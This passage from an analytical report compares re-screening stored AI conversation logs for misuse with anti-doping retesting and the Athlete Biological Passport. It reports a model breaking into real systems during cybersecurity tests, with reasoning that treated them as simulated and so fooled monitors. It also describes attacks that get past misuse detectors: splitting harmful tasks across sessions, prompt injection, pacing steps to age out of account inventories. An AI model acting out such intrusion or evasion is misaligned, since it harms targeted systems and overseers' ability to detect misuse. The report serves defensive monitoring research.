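The monitor did worse than other methods on some tests. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, it wrongly flagged 0.56 percent and Kimi K3 only 0.03 percent, although the two procedures differed. Text classifiers were also better at recognising single harmful requests when the researchers allowed few false alarms. In a replay of attacks by an outside company's automated tester, the monitor reduced the share that succeeded unnoticed from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. The tester had no chance to adapt to the monitor, yet at least one successful attack went unflagged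 for 16 of the 88 harmful goals.

A stored log contains the text but not the activations, which would take up far more space. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each producing 8,000 numbers per token, and each number takes two bytes. The activations for one token then take about one megabyte, while its text takes about four bytes. The activations for a session of 19,000 tokens, roughly the median in the Beam tests, would take about 18 gigabytes.

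A company can instead recompute the activations by passing the stored text through the model again, as Alfano and colleagues did to train their monitor. To reproduce the original activations, the company must have kept the same version of the model and the exact input, including any hidden instructions. It must also pay to process every conversation a second time. A newer model's activations will be different, but they may still reveal misuse.

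The slow method used to label the monitor's training data may be more useful for re-screening than the monitor. In that method, a language model worked through a series of policy questions about each chunk, often with several calls. This would delay live replies too much, but it is practical for searching old logs because no user is waiting for a reply.

### From one example to a new detector

Peng, Michael and colleagues argued in *Rapid Response* (2024) that AI companies should get better at noticing new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly, rather than relying on a defence to withstand every jailbreak. They assumed that a company could recognise a successful jailbreak after the user had received the answer, for instance through a slower review.

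The researchers tested the idea on six types of jailbreak and three models. For each type, they used a language model to generate about 1,000 prompts similar to one successful example. They then trained a classifier on these and on harmless prompts. Attacks of the same type became more than 240 times less likely to succeed, and modified versions more than 15 times less likely. Generating more prompts from each example helped a lot, while using a more capable model to generate them helped only modestly.

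AI companies soon adopted the approach. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic listed rapid response alongside offline monitoring and payments for reported jailbreaks. Later research has focused on making live detection more accurate and having it use less compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines separate classifiers with simple activation monitors, and the Beam monitor extends that work to long sessions in which a model uses tools.

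Rapid response could also support re-screening. Once a company has trained a classifier on a newly reported jailbreak, it can run the classifier over stored logs to find who used the jailbreak earlier. Peng and colleagues tested only whether rapid response stops new attacks.

### Two large searches at Anthropic

No AI company appears to have published results from re-screening its customers' logs with a better misuse detector. Anthropic has described two similar searches of other stored conversations.

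From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the conversations of contractors who test and rate Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people produced 133 million exchanges in that time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message these people had sent.

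Claude flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which testers deliberately sought harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 from the exercises, and found no clear misuse.

This was a late first screening, because no detector had checked the conversations before. It is still the best evidence that a company can search a large archive without being overwhelmed by false alarms. Claude raised about nine flags per million exchanges, whereas a detector with 99.9 percent specificity would have raised about 1,000. But Anthropic could dismiss most of the flags because it knew who its testers were and what they had been asked to do, and it would know much less about ordinary customers. The search also can't show how many harmful conversations Claude missed.

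The other search looked for misconduct by the models. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. In August, while collecting files for the independent evaluator METR, staff noticed relevant transcripts that the search had left out and found a fourth incident, from January.

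Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The first search had missed the fourth incident because its transcript was not among those searched, so a better detector would have missed it too.

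Anthropic has mainly published methods and case studies on customers' conversations. *Clio* describes a system that summarised patterns in a million Claude conversations. The company also uses this system to find coordinated abuse and unexpected problems. Anthropic calls its intelligence programme a "safety net" for harms that its standard detection missed. Those investigations find misuse late, but the case studies don't show how much more a newer detector would find.

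### Nine thousand real cases and a million false alarms

Suppose a company re-screens a billion stored conversations, 10,000 of which are harmful. The new detector has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99.9 percent. It finds 9,000 of the harmful conversations but also flags about a million harmless ones, so its precision is about 0.9 percent. At five minutes per flag, human review would take about 84,000 hours.

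The company could run a second check on the flagged conversations. Suppose this check has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's. About 8,100 harmful and 10,000 harmless conversations would remain flagged. Precision would rise to 45 percent, and review time would fall to about 1,500 hours.

In practice, the two detectors will make some of the same mistakes. If the first flags a security professional's request to test a break-in technique, the second probably will too, for the same reason. Detectors trained on similar examples are also likely to miss the same kinds of misuse. If the second check cleared only 80 percent of the false alarms, 200,000 would remain and precision would be about 4 percent.

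Overlap between the two detectors can help keep harmful conversations in the results. The ones the first detector finds are probably more obvious, so the second check may keep more than 90 percent of them. It can't recover any the first detector missed.

A company can reduce the overlap between its detectors' errors by combining different kinds of detector. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports tests on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get help with dangerous weapons. The errors of an activation monitor and a separate classifier were more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers. Human reviewers can add information that neither detector has, such as the customer's explanation.

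Choosing which conversations to screen can help even more. Suppose the company can identify the riskiest 1 percent of conversations, and these include half of the harmful ones. The table compares screening only these with screening everything.

| Conversations screened | Check | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | First detector only | 9,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
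| All | Independent second check | 8,100 | 10,000 | 45% |
| All | Second check that clears only 80% of false alarms | 8,100 | 200,000 | 4% |
| Riskiest 1% | First detector only | 4,500 | 10,000 | 31% |
| Riskiest 1% | Independent second check | 4,050 | 100 | 98% |

Selecting which conversations to re-screen raises precision because it raises the base rate of harmful ones, as it did when the IOC chose the most suspicious London samples first. But it leaves half of the harmful conversations unexamined. Past flags are a poor basis for selection, because a successful jailbreak may have raised none. Better criteria may be the conversation's subject, the model's capabilities, or the period when a jailbreak was circulating. If the company has the jailbreak, it can search for close matches, much as laboratories compared urine with pure THG.

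A cheap first detector can save money, but it also misses some real cases. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for signs that Claude might disempower its users, using a small model to discard unlikely conversations before a larger one read the rest. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the small model discarded 78 percent, including about 12 percent of the cases the study was looking for. A similar loss in the billion-conversation example would reduce the 9,000 real cases found to about 7,900.

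### Why a log is harder to interpret than urine

Stored conversations do not decay as urine samples do, but they can be harder to interpret. Under strict liability, a banned steroid in an athlete's sample proves a violation regardless of intent, whereas misuse of a model often depends on what the customer intended and was authorised to do.

Anthropic's rules for its cybersecurity classifiers treat taking malware apart to see how it works as benign, but prohibit debugging it. A customer who pastes in malicious code and asks why it crashes might be doing either. The company could ask for an explanation at the time, but if re-screening flags the conversation a year later, the customer may have left or may no longer have the records that would show the work was authorised.

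The log may also contain a false explanation. Anthropic ran its new monitors over the old incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. The monitors that read the model's written reasoning missed the case involving Claude Mythos 5 because, based on that reasoning, they treated the systems as simulated. A detector might make the same mistake with a customer who pretends to be an authorised tester.

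The nearest equivalent to a B sample for checking the detector's judgement is evidence from outside the conversation, such as a company's confirmation that it hired the customer to test its systems, or a victim's report of an attack that used code from the conversation. A sealed copy of the log would not work, because the same detector would normally make the same mistake on it.

### What a late finding can still do

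Finding an old jailbreak in the logs may close less of the original gap than it seems to, because a new detector that recognises the jailbreak can already block it in new conversations. The old logs are more useful for showing what the people who used the jailbreak asked for, what the model produced and how they varied the wording. Rapid response can turn even one such variant into training data. Someone should check the variant first, because training on false alarms would make the detector block harmless requests.

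The company can also search for related accounts, since someone who used a jailbreak a year ago may still be a customer under another name. Connecting the accounts depends on detection across conversations, and sometimes the decisive clue comes from outside the company. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI found the suspect's second ChatGPT account only after police released the suspect's name, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*.

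Victims may benefit most from re-screening. Investigators can learn from a log which organisation is under attack, which weakness the attacker planned to use and which passwords have already been stolen. The organisation can then look for an intruder who may still be inside its systems. About seven months after its fourth incident, Anthropic discovered it and notified the affected parties. According to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic also shares what it learns from misuse investigations with authorities and other companies where it considers this appropriate.

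Detecting misuse later cannot take back the AI's answer, which the user may have copied, acted on or passed on within minutes. Late detection is therefore more useful when the harm takes longer to develop. Ransomware may have done its damage within days, long before a new detector exists. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to obtain materials and get the laboratory work right, so a search of the logs several months later might still be in time.

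## The Athlete Biological Passport: comparing athletes with their own past

Retesting cannot expose a transfusion of an athlete's own blood, and it may miss drugs that are near copies of the body's own hormones. Authorities use the Athlete Biological Passport to look for the effects of this kind of doping. Its software compares each new measurement of an athlete with the earlier ones.

### Why sport began to look for effects

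EPO shows the difficulty because the hormone that drug companies make to treat anaemia closely resembles the one the kidneys release. *The Athlete Biological Passport* (Sottas, Robinson and colleagues, 2011) reports six licensed versions of the drug, plus more than 90 copies available in countries with weak drug regulation.

Laboratories can tell manufactured EPO from natural EPO in urine, but only for a few days after an injection. *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists* (Heuberger, van Eenoo and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in which the standard urine test caught nearly every treated cyclist three to six days after an injection, about half after seven days and none after 13. Red blood cells live for about 120 days, so the extra cells EPO produces can help an athlete long after the drug has gone.

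Blood transfusions are even harder to detect. An athlete stores some blood, waits for the body to replace it and puts the stored blood back before a race. *The evolving science of detection of 'blood doping'* notes that no direct test exists for transfusions of an athlete's own blood. In 2006 Spanish police found EPO, steroids and bags of blood in an investigation called Operación Puerto. According to *Athlete biological passport* (Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić, 2024), that discovery turned attention to indirect methods of detection.

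Sports federations had already tried a simple indirect method in the 1990s. They set one limit for everyone, such as 175 grams of haemoglobin per litre of blood for men, and temporarily suspended athletes who exceeded it. Haemoglobin is the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen. Some people exceed such limits naturally. Dragčević and colleagues cite research in which one in ten elite male rowers had blood that was more than 51 percent red cells without doping. A man with a natural haemoglobin level of 142 grams per litre, on the other hand, could raise it by 30 through doping and still pass. Comparing athletes with their own past measurements reduces both problems.

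Another advantage, according to Sottas and colleagues, is that measuring the body's response should work even against drugs that nobody has invented yet. Chemists have to develop a new test for almost every new drug, but the human body will respond to extra red cells ten years from now much as it does today.

### The three modules

The International Cycling Union was the first federation to use the passport, in 2008. WADA published common rules for the blood module in 2009 and added a steroid module in 2014, according to the *ABP Operating Guidelines* (2017). WADA added a hormone module in August 2023, as the ITA (2024) reported, and introduced steroid measurements in blood at the same time.

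| Module | Introduced | Sample | Main measurements | Doping it may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 2008 in cycling, 2009 under WADA's rules | Blood | Haemoglobin and young red blood cells | EPO and transfusions |
| Steroid | 2014 | Urine, and since 2023 also blood | Testosterone, related steroids and the ratios between them | Testosterone and other steroids, swapped urine |
| Hormone | 2023 | Blood | Two proteins that rise after growth hormone use | Growth hormone |

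The steroid module shows why a personal baseline matters. Laboratories have long compared testosterone with epitestosterone, a related steroid that does not increase when someone takes testosterone. The usual ratio is about 1, and WADA treats anything above 4 as suspicious. But people who lack a particular gene have a much lower ratio. In a study cited by Dragčević and colleagues, 80 percent of Asian athletes lacked it, compared with 7 percent of Caucasian athletes. Someone whose ratio is normally 0.1 could take testosterone and reach 1, still well below 4, but the tenfold rise would stand out in a personal record.

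Besides THG, BALCO supplied its customers with "the Cream", which got around the old test by combining testosterone with epitestosterone to keep the ratio between the two steady. The steroid module therefore tracks several other ratios. A sudden change in the whole profile can also show that the urine came from someone else, though this would not help against a swap like those at Sochi, where the replacement urine was the athlete's own.

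### The OFF-score

The blood module includes 12 measurements and two scores calculated from them. The software raises a flag on only two of these values: haemoglobin and the OFF-score, which combines haemoglobin with reticulocytes, the young red cells that the bone marrow has just released:

OFF-score = haemoglobin in g/L − 60 × √(reticulocytes as a percentage of red cells)

An athlete with 150 g/L of haemoglobin and 1.0 percent reticulocytes scores 150 − 60 × 1, or 90. With 165 g/L and 0.25 percent, the score is 165 − 60 × 0.5, or 135. The male cross-country skiers in a study described below averaged 91.

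A high score means that the athlete has plenty of haemoglobin but is making few new red cells. This happens after someone stops taking EPO or receives a transfusion, because the body has more red cells than it needs and slows production. A fall in the score can be as suspicious as a rise, because the score drops while EPO is stimulating the marrow or after an athlete has given blood for storage.

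### How the limits adapt to one athlete

The passport uses a Bayesian model, which starts with what is known about people in general and revises it as evidence about one person arrives. The simplest version for haemoglobin needs three numbers. Suppose the population average is 148 g/L, individual averages vary around it with a standard deviation of 9 g/L, and each person's readings vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 5 g/L.

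Before the first test, the software doesn't know the athlete's average, so it has to allow for both kinds of variation. It squares the two deviations, which gives variances of 81 and 25, and adds them. A range that covers 99 percent of clean readings extends 2.58 standard deviations each way:

148 ± 2.58 × √(81 + 25) = about 121 to 175

A first reading of 160 would pass easily. Now suppose that the athlete has instead given five readings averaging 142. The software estimates the athlete's true average by combining the population average with the five readings. It divides each by its variance, so that the more reliable information counts for more:

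estimated average = (148 ÷ 81 + 5 × 142 ÷ 25) ÷ (1 ÷ 81 + 5 ÷ 25) = 142.3

The readings now account for 94 percent of the estimate. Some uncertainty about the true average remains, with a variance of 1 ÷ (1 ÷ 81 + 5 ÷ 25), or 4.7. The range for the sixth reading is therefore:

142.3 ± 2.58 × √(4.7 + 25) = about 128 to 156

A reading of 160 now raises a flag. The table shows how quickly the range narrows if the readings keep averaging 142.

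| Earlier readings | 99 percent range for the next one | Result for a reading of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121 to 175 | Passes |
| 1 | 126 to 161 | Passes |
| 2 | 127 to 158 | Flagged |
| 5 | 128 to 156 | Flagged |
| Very many | 129 to 155 | Flagged |

The first two readings narrow an athlete's expected range the most. Later readings can hardly narrow it further, because an athlete's values vary from day to day even when their average is known exactly. The official software also accounts for sex, age, type of sport and altitude. Sottas and colleagues show the passport of a cyclist whose haemoglobin limits moved from 124–172 to 121–150 over nine tests. The cyclist was later convicted of using CERA, the long-acting form of EPO that laboratories also found in the Beijing retests.

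The result depends heavily on how much variation is assumed to be normal. *Within-individual haemoglobin variation and the athlete biological passport*, a study of 13,887 readings from elite athletes, cites an earlier published variance of 39.86, or a standard deviation of 6.3. Using 6.3 instead of 5 would make the range after five readings about 125 to 160.2, and the reading of 160 would narrowly pass.

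The software also checks the whole sequence of an athlete's readings, since a profile can swing suspiciously even if every reading stays within its range. It flags a sequence only if fewer than one in 1,000 clean athletes would be expected to produce it.

Doping before the first reading can distort the model's estimate of an athlete's normal range. Suppose our athlete, whose natural level is 142, used EPO before each of the first five tests and averaged 160. The range would settle at about 145 to 173. Another doped reading of 160 would look normal, but if the athlete stopped doping, the return to 142 would be flagged. Comparing an account with its own history would have the same problem if the user had misused an AI model from the first day.

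Testing too often can cause a milder version of this problem. If an athlete's haemoglobin rises slowly and testers measure it every few days, each slightly higher reading raises the limits.

### Altitude, plasma and other innocent causes

Haemoglobin is measured as a concentration, so it changes with the amount of plasma, the liquid part of blood, even if the number of red cells stays the same. Someone with 5 litres of blood, 3 litres of it plasma, and 750 grams of haemoglobin has a concentration of 150 g/L. If plasma increases by 10 percent, the concentration falls to about 142 g/L. In *Estimation of Plasma Volume by Machine Learning* (2025), Krumm, Lewis and colleagues note that plasma can change by as much as 25 percent within hours. An increase of that size would lower this person's concentration to about 130 g/L.

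Hard exercise briefly concentrates the blood, while weeks of endurance training dilute it. Riders' haemoglobin fell by 11.5 percent during one Tour de France. Drinking a lot also dilutes the blood, and an athlete may do this on purpose to hide a high reading. To limit the effect of exercise, athletes must wait an hour after exercising before they give a passport sample, according to the ITA's guide *The Athlete Biological Passport (ABP)* (2026).

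Altitude raises haemoglobin because thin air makes the body produce more EPO. According to Dragčević and colleagues, the rise levels off at about 9 g/L after roughly 1,000 kilometre-hours, or three weeks at 2,000 metres. After descent, reticulocytes (young red blood cells) fall, and haemoglobin can take two weeks to return to normal. EPO doping also leaves high haemoglobin and few reticulocytes. Athletes therefore report recent stays at altitude on a form when they give blood, and reviewers can compare the form with the whereabouts records that athletes must file.

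In *Yearly intrasubject variability of hematological biomarkers in elite athletes*, Krumm, Lundby and colleagues (2024) tested how often innocent causes raise flags. They took blood every month for a year from 20 elite cross-country skiers and 20 moderately trained students, and entered the results in a training version of WADA's software. Not counting each person's first three readings, the software raised ten flags for the skiers and two for the students. Eight of the 20 skiers had at least one flag.

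At a setting of 99 percent, about 1 percent of clean haemoglobin readings should raise a flag. Among the skiers, between 3 and 4 percent of readings did. The researchers presumed that all the participants were clean. If they were, an elite skier's normal routine of altitude camps and heavy training causes more false alarms than the model predicts. The exact rate is uncertain because the study included only 20 skiers.

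The researchers also tried to correct the limits for changes in plasma volume, which they estimated from eight substances in the blood. The correction removed six of the 12 flags but created 19 new ones, 18 of them for skiers. The 2025 study used the same participants but estimated plasma volume with a machine-learning model based on the routine blood count. This method accounted for six of the eight haemoglobin flags and added none. However, its estimates correlated only moderately with measured plasma volume (about 0.4), so they may be more useful as a hint to a human reviewer than as an automatic correction.

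Other researchers are less worried about false alarms. *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport*, a review of possible innocent causes of abnormal results, describes the individual limits as "rather robust".

### From a flag to a hearing

Experts review a passport flag before anyone is accused of doping. For most tests for substances that the body also makes, anti-doping rules set the limit so that only about one clean sample in 10,000 would exceed it. The passport flags about one clean sample in 100. Equey, Pastor and colleagues (2021), in *Application of the Athlete Biological Passport approach to the detection of growth hormone doping*, explain that this less strict limit makes the software sensitive, and that expert review then provides the specificity needed to punish anyone.

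The review is necessary because repeated testing increases the number of false alarms. A clean athlete with ten haemoglobin readings has about a 10 percent chance of at least one flag, even if the model is perfectly accurate. Testers collect more than 30,000 passport blood samples a year, according to Astolfi et al. (2021). Even if every sample came from a clean athlete, the haemoglobin readings alone would produce about 300 flags a year.

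A specialist office called an Athlete Passport Management Unit receives the flag and sends the profile to an expert, who does not see the athlete's name. The expert may judge it normal, suspicious, likely doping or a likely medical condition. If the expert judges it likely doping, two more experts review the profile, and all three must agree before the case can continue. They also examine the laboratory's records and how the blood was transported. Staff must keep the blood cool but not freeze it, because damaged cells would give false counts.

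The athlete then has a chance to explain the change. Athletes commonly cite illness, blood loss or altitude, and the experts consider whether the explanation fits the change's size and timing. For example, Dragčević and colleagues note that athletes often attribute a drop in haemoglobin to heavy menstrual bleeding, although research has found that the menstrual cycle has little effect on the profile. If the experts still agree that the profile points to doping, officials can bring a charge and the case goes to a hearing.

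Because a passport does not show a drug in the athlete's body, officials must prove that the athlete used a banned substance or method, though they need not say which one. After a positive urine test, the drug's presence is enough to establish a violation.

The case of Simona Halep, a former world number one in tennis, shows how hard that can be. Her urine sample from the US Open in August 2022 contained roxadustat, an anaemia drug that makes the body produce more red blood cells. Tennis authorities brought a second charge based on her passport, particularly a blood sample from 22 September. In September 2023 an independent tribunal found violations on both charges and banned her for four years.

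The Court of Arbitration for Sport dismissed the passport charge in March 2024. Unlike the first tribunal, the arbitrators took into account a private blood sample that Halep had given on 9 September, shortly before an operation. She had also said publicly that she would play no more tournaments that year. Both facts made the suggested doping less plausible, and the arbitrators were not "comfortably satisfied" that it had happened, the standard of proof in such cases. They upheld the roxadustat charge but cut the ban to nine months because they accepted that a contaminated supplement was the likely source.

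The ruling shows that one more reading, taken at the right time, can change how arbitrators interpret a passport, though it doesn't show that the profile was normal.

### Why the passport aims more tests than it convicts

*Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* counted more than 180 rule violations from the passport's introduction in 2009 to about 2022, or roughly 14 a year, from tens of thousands of samples. Cases against leading athletes still occur. According to Insider Sport's *Cycling doping cases fall in 2025, says MPCC* (2026), a rider in the WorldTour, cycling's top division, was suspended over passport anomalies in 2025, the division's first suspension in two years. In athletics, the AIU's *Annual Report 2024* lists 26 cases that did not rest on a positive test, but that total includes cases based on missed tests, tampering and the Moscow data as well as passport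 cases.

The passport leads to far more tests than charges. In 2024 the ITA's passport unit handled over 44,350 notifications about athletes' profiles, which led to 6,414 follow-up actions and 2,432 requests for targeted tests (ITA, 2025). That is about one test request for every 18 notifications.

Officials need less certainty to target an athlete for testing than to convict one. If a suspicious profile has an innocent cause, the athlete loses an hour to another test. If the cause is doping, the tester may arrive while the drug is still detectable. Timing matters a great deal with EPO because the urine test in the trial by Heuberger and colleagues worked well for less than a week. A blood profile that suggests recent use therefore gives officials a reason to collect urine immediately. If that urine contains EPO, they no longer need to argue about whether a change in plasma volume or time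 at altitude explains the profile.

According to Equey and colleagues, officials can also respond to a flag by running further analyses on samples they already have, opening an investigation or putting samples into long-term storage. The passport can therefore also help officials decide which samples to keep for retesting.

The passport's main practical weakness is a shortage of readings. Equey and colleagues collected seven years of growth hormone tests on 11,455 elite athletes, and 56 percent of the samples came from athletes who were tested only once. Only 931 athletes, or 8 percent, had at least three results, the usual minimum for a basic personal profile. Those tests predate the hormone module, so the athletes were not being followed for a passport. But the number of tests per athlete is still limited. The ITA (2026) reports that it collected 41,770 samples, including urine, from 17,300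 athletes in 2025, an average of between two and three each.

### Small doses and missed cases

In 2011 Ashenden, Gough and colleagues published the best-known challenge to the blood module, *Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO doping*. They gave ten trained men small, frequent doses of EPO for up to 12 weeks and entered one blood result every four weeks into WADA's software. The men's total haemoglobin rose by an average of 113 grams, about the amount in two or three bags of blood, but with so few participants the change was not statistically significant.

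The software flagged none of the readings taken during the treatment. Two sequences came close to the 99.9 percent limit, at 99.88 and 99.87 percent. The only reading it flagged in the study was taken before the man received any EPO.

The study was a hard test of the software in some ways. It used a 99.9 percent limit for single readings, while the passport now uses 99 percent. No expert reviewed the profiles, and the researchers stopped measuring when the injections ended. They expected that the OFF-score would have risen sharply over the following weeks and probably raised flags. An athlete who stops injecting before a competition would also go through this period, but only a test at the right time would detect the rise.

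Heuberger and colleagues got a much better result when they gave 48 trained cyclists weekly injections of EPO or a harmless salt solution for eight weeks. Neither the cyclists nor the two passport specialists who reviewed the profiles knew who had received which. Each specialist marked 21 of the 23 complete EPO profiles as positive or suspicious, a sensitivity of 91 percent. One specialist cleared all 24 cyclists in the salt solution group, and the second wrongly suspected one of them.

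Several differences may explain the gap between the two studies' results. The cyclists mostly received larger doses, the blood samples included two from the weeks after the last injection, and experts judged the overall pattern instead of requiring a value to cross a threshold. The researchers also built their own approximation of the model because they did not have access to WADA's software.

The figure of 91 percent is also generous, because it counts "suspicious" as a success. The specialists called only 14 and 15 of the 23 profiles positive, or 61 and 65 percent. That fits how the passport is used, because it is more useful for choosing whom to test again than for proving a case. The specificity is uncertain too, because even with no mistakes among 24 clean people, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 12 percent.

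The hormone module has similar limits. In a trial by Equey and colleagues, 27 amateur athletes took growth hormone for three weeks, and the passport method flagged 20 of them at some point. It flagged 17 after the treatment had ended, when the hormone itself is hard to detect. Detection rates depended on the dose and the day. One week into treatment, the combined score flagged from 13 to 71 percent of athletes, depending on the dose group.

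Laboratories are looking for markers that respond to smaller doses. Loria, Cox and colleagues (2021) report in *The use of RNA-based 5'-aminolevulinate synthase 2 biomarkers in dried blood spots* that measuring RNA that young red cells use to make haemoglobin improves the detection of small EPO doses. If adopted, such a test would also need far less blood than the present one.

### Whether the passport has reduced blood doping

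Athletes seem to respond to blood monitoring, but not always by stopping doping. Ashenden and colleagues report that after cross-country skiing expanded blood testing in the late 1990s, a decade before the passport, skiers' average haemoglobin fell from 162 g/L to 148 g/L. It then rose gradually while reticulocytes fell, which suggests that some skiers had found new ways to manipulate their blood.

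WADA's passport specialist Reid Aikin says in Cyclingnews' *WADA to add hormone passport after success of blood, steroid profiling* (2022) that where the passport has been in place for a long time, "the use does go down". The best-known estimates from athletics only weakly support this. Faiss and colleagues (2020) compared blood results from the 2011 and 2013 world championships with the patterns expected in clean and doped populations. They estimated that 18 percent of endurance athletes had used blood doping in 2011 and 15 percent in 2013, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

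This method can estimate how many athletes doped without identifying any of them, much as a survey can. It depends on knowing what blood looks like in athletes who don't dope, so an unusual number of athletes arriving from altitude, for example, could distort it. But even if the true figure were half the estimate, it would far exceed the number of athletes convicted using the passport. Mark Schmidt's doping ring also operated for years while cycling and skiing were using the passport.

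Iljukov and colleagues (2020) found that leading Russian women ran slower at their national championships after the passport was introduced. The passport may have deterred runners from doping, but bans had also removed some of the fastest competitors, and race times alone can't show how much each contributed.

Some researchers want to add athletes' performance results to the passport. *A Bayesian Approach for the Use of Athlete Performance Data Within Anti-doping* (2018) proposes a "performance passport" that would flag unexpected improvements for targeted testing. The researchers built their model with data from 300 shot-putters and tested it on another 52. It scored 0.97 on a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups, where 1 is perfect. But only two of the 52 had been convicted of doping, and the model classified both as clean.

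## Profiling AI accounts over time

A haemoglobin reading of 160 g/L can be normal for one athlete and suspicious for another, so the athlete biological passport is used to compare it with the athlete's earlier readings. A request to an AI model can also be ambiguous. In 2026 Anthropic banned a buyer who was procuring goods for Russian government and defence customers while evading European trade controls. Each request, such as a price enquiry or a search for suppliers, looked ordinary. Detecting this kind of misuse may require analysing a whole conversation, everything one account has sent, or the traffic of many linked accounts.

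### Splitting a harmful task into harmless parts

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much an attacker gains by splitting a task. An expert divided two harmful projects, a phishing kit and a petrol bomb, into steps, which the researchers gave to nine models in 1,080 trials. A trial succeeded if the combined answers contained at least half the parts on a checklist.

When the models saw every step in one prompt, 18.7 percent of the trials succeeded. The rate rose to 26 percent when the steps came one after another in a single conversation, and to 37.4 percent when each step went to a fresh session. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the steps were split, which suggests that models refuse less often when they can't see the whole plan. Splitting made little difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. The averages come from only two projects, so they are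 weak evidence of how often real attackers succeed, but they do show that a detector limited to one session can miss important parts of a plan.

### Reading the whole conversation

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests what a detector gains from seeing earlier messages. The benchmark contains about 6,200 simulated records of a model working as an agent. In some, the user has split a harmful goal into 3 to 13 requests. In others, the harmful instruction comes from an outside source, such as an email the agent reads (prompt injection).

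The researchers compared 17 detector set-ups and let each flag at most 10 percent of the harmless records. They also checked whether the first flag fell within the "harm window", which runs from the agent's first harmful step to the completion of the goal. The table shows four set-ups on the split-up goals, all with Google's Gemma 4 as the detector.

| What the detector reads and judges | Sensitivity | First flag within the harm window |
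|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, judging the tasks together | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages picked out of the conversation first | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole conversation clearly helps. The approach builds on the sequential monitors that Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, which judge a user's requests together as each new one arrives. Chen's group also supplied the benchmark's split-up tasks. Pramod and colleagues report that Chen's group had found the pattern harder to recognise when random harmless requests are inserted between the harmful ones.

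The low figures in the last column come almost entirely from flags raised too early, often on preparatory steps. A live detector with this fault would interrupt people before anything harmful had happened. The fault matters much less in re-screening, because the conversation is already over.

False alarms are the greater obstacle for re-screening. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 96 percent of harmful conversations but also flags 10 percent of harmless ones, only about 1 percent of the conversations it flags will be harmful. With most of the models tested, the detectors also flagged between 28 and 48 percent of conversations in which the agent had refused to take the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because no harm followed, but for an account's profile, a refused request may still be useful evidence of what the user was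 trying to do.

The detector that judged the tasks together also did poorly on prompt injection attacks. It scored 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the detector that judged the agent's latest action scored 0.985. The first detector was meant to detect malicious users, but in these attacks the user was the victim. An account's history can therefore contain harmful acts that its owner never requested.

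The benchmark is limited because Gemma 4 generated all the agents' replies and simulated their tools, and because the main tests did not include attackers who adapt to the detector.

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that uses fixed rules. It reduces each exchange to 15 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the user has stated a harmful aim and whether the reply gives a specific method. Ten rules then flag forbidden combinations of these facts. A harmful request alone never triggers a rule, but one rule applies when a user states a harmful aim, asks the model to continue in the next message and receives substantive help.

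Across three sets totaling 10,075 conversations, SpecGuard's sensitivity ranged from 91 to 98 percent and its false-alarm rate from 2.8 to 10.7 percent. None of the four detectors that judged each exchange separately caught more than 63 percent in any set, although most of them raised fewer false alarms. Six of SpecGuard's rules connect one exchange with the next. Adding them to the other four produced 381 more correct detections and only 20 more false alarms.

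SpecGuard also has a mode for stored conversations, which makes it unusually suitable for re-screening. It replays each conversation in order and lists the messages behind every alarm, so a reviewer can see why it was raised. In the speed test, one desktop-class processor took about 0.07 seconds per conversation, so about 785 such processors could re-screen a billion conversations in a day. But SpecGuard identifies facts by matching fixed text patterns, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the rules could help attackers evade them.

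### Adding up an account's sessions

If an attacker starts a fresh session for each step, a detector has to connect the sessions. Isak and Dressman's proposed detector keeps a list of the components each kind of attack needs. It adds the components an account obtains in each session to a running inventory, and flags the account once the inventory contains a large enough share of any attack's list.

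An inventory is hard to dilute because harmless sessions remove nothing from it. They can, however, lower an account's average risk score, much as drinking water lowers an athlete's haemoglobin reading.

But honest users collect components too. A web developer may write a login page one month and code for sending emails the next. Suppose an attack needs five components, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of appearing in each session of an honest user. The chance that the user has collected all five is about 0.02 percent after ten sessions but 49 percent after 100. A company could delete old sessions from the inventory, but a patient attacker could then avoid detection by waiting between steps.

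Some components may also be missing because the attacker got them elsewhere. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes an attacker who also has a weaker model without safeguards. It reports that detectors that read one prompt at a time miss such attacks, while detectors that keep a history show promise. In a real case that Anthropic has seen, a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude is unavailable sent the prompts that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic's own logs would lack those requests, which are the most revealing ones.

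### The espionage campaign of 2025

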